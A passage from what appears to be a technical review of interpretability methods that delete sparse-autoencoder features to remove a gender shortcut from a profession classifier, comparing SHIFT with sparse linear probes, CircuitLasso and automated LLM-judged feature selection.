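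The sparse linear probe, a simpler method that fits a new classifier to a small number of features, beat deletion alone by almost 18 points on both Gemma models. Because the probe involves training, the fairer comparison is with SHIFT after retraining, which beat the probe by 3.7 points on the smaller Gemma model and 1.0 on the larger. The 1-point lead is weak evidence that SHIFT is better, because the probe's published figures are all whole or half percentages, unlike those for the other methods, and may be rounded.

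CircuitLasso's main advantage is speed. It found the features in 36 to 107 seconds, compared with 258 to 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time a person spent reading them. For someone editing a large model, reading the features is likely to take longer than finding them.

### Replacing the human judge

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reran SHIFT with autoencoders specialised in rare concepts and replaced the human judge with an automatic search. The search tried removing between 1 and 200 of the features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced data. The specialised autoencoders improved accuracy by 1.7% over a general one. The search is a reasonable way to compare autoencoders, but it gives up SHIFT's main advantage of not needing balanced data. An editor with such data could train on it directly and reach 93% accuracy.

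*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) still selects features by meaning, but uses a language model to judge which ones are irrelevant to the task. The benchmark removes those features and measures how the classifier's accuracy changes. This is much closer to deletion by automated label than the original SHIFT. The benchmark is again meant to rank autoencoders, so a good score means that one autoencoder separates concepts better than another, not that deletion is the best way to repair the classifier.

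A language model could also judge the 67 features from the original experiment, so that its choices could be compared with the human ones. If it chose nearly the same 55, the one manual step in SHIFT would be unnecessary for this task. A harder test would use a shortcut that nobody had named in advance. Gender is easy to suspect in biographies of nurses and professors, and it is hard to write instructions for the judge without hinting at it.
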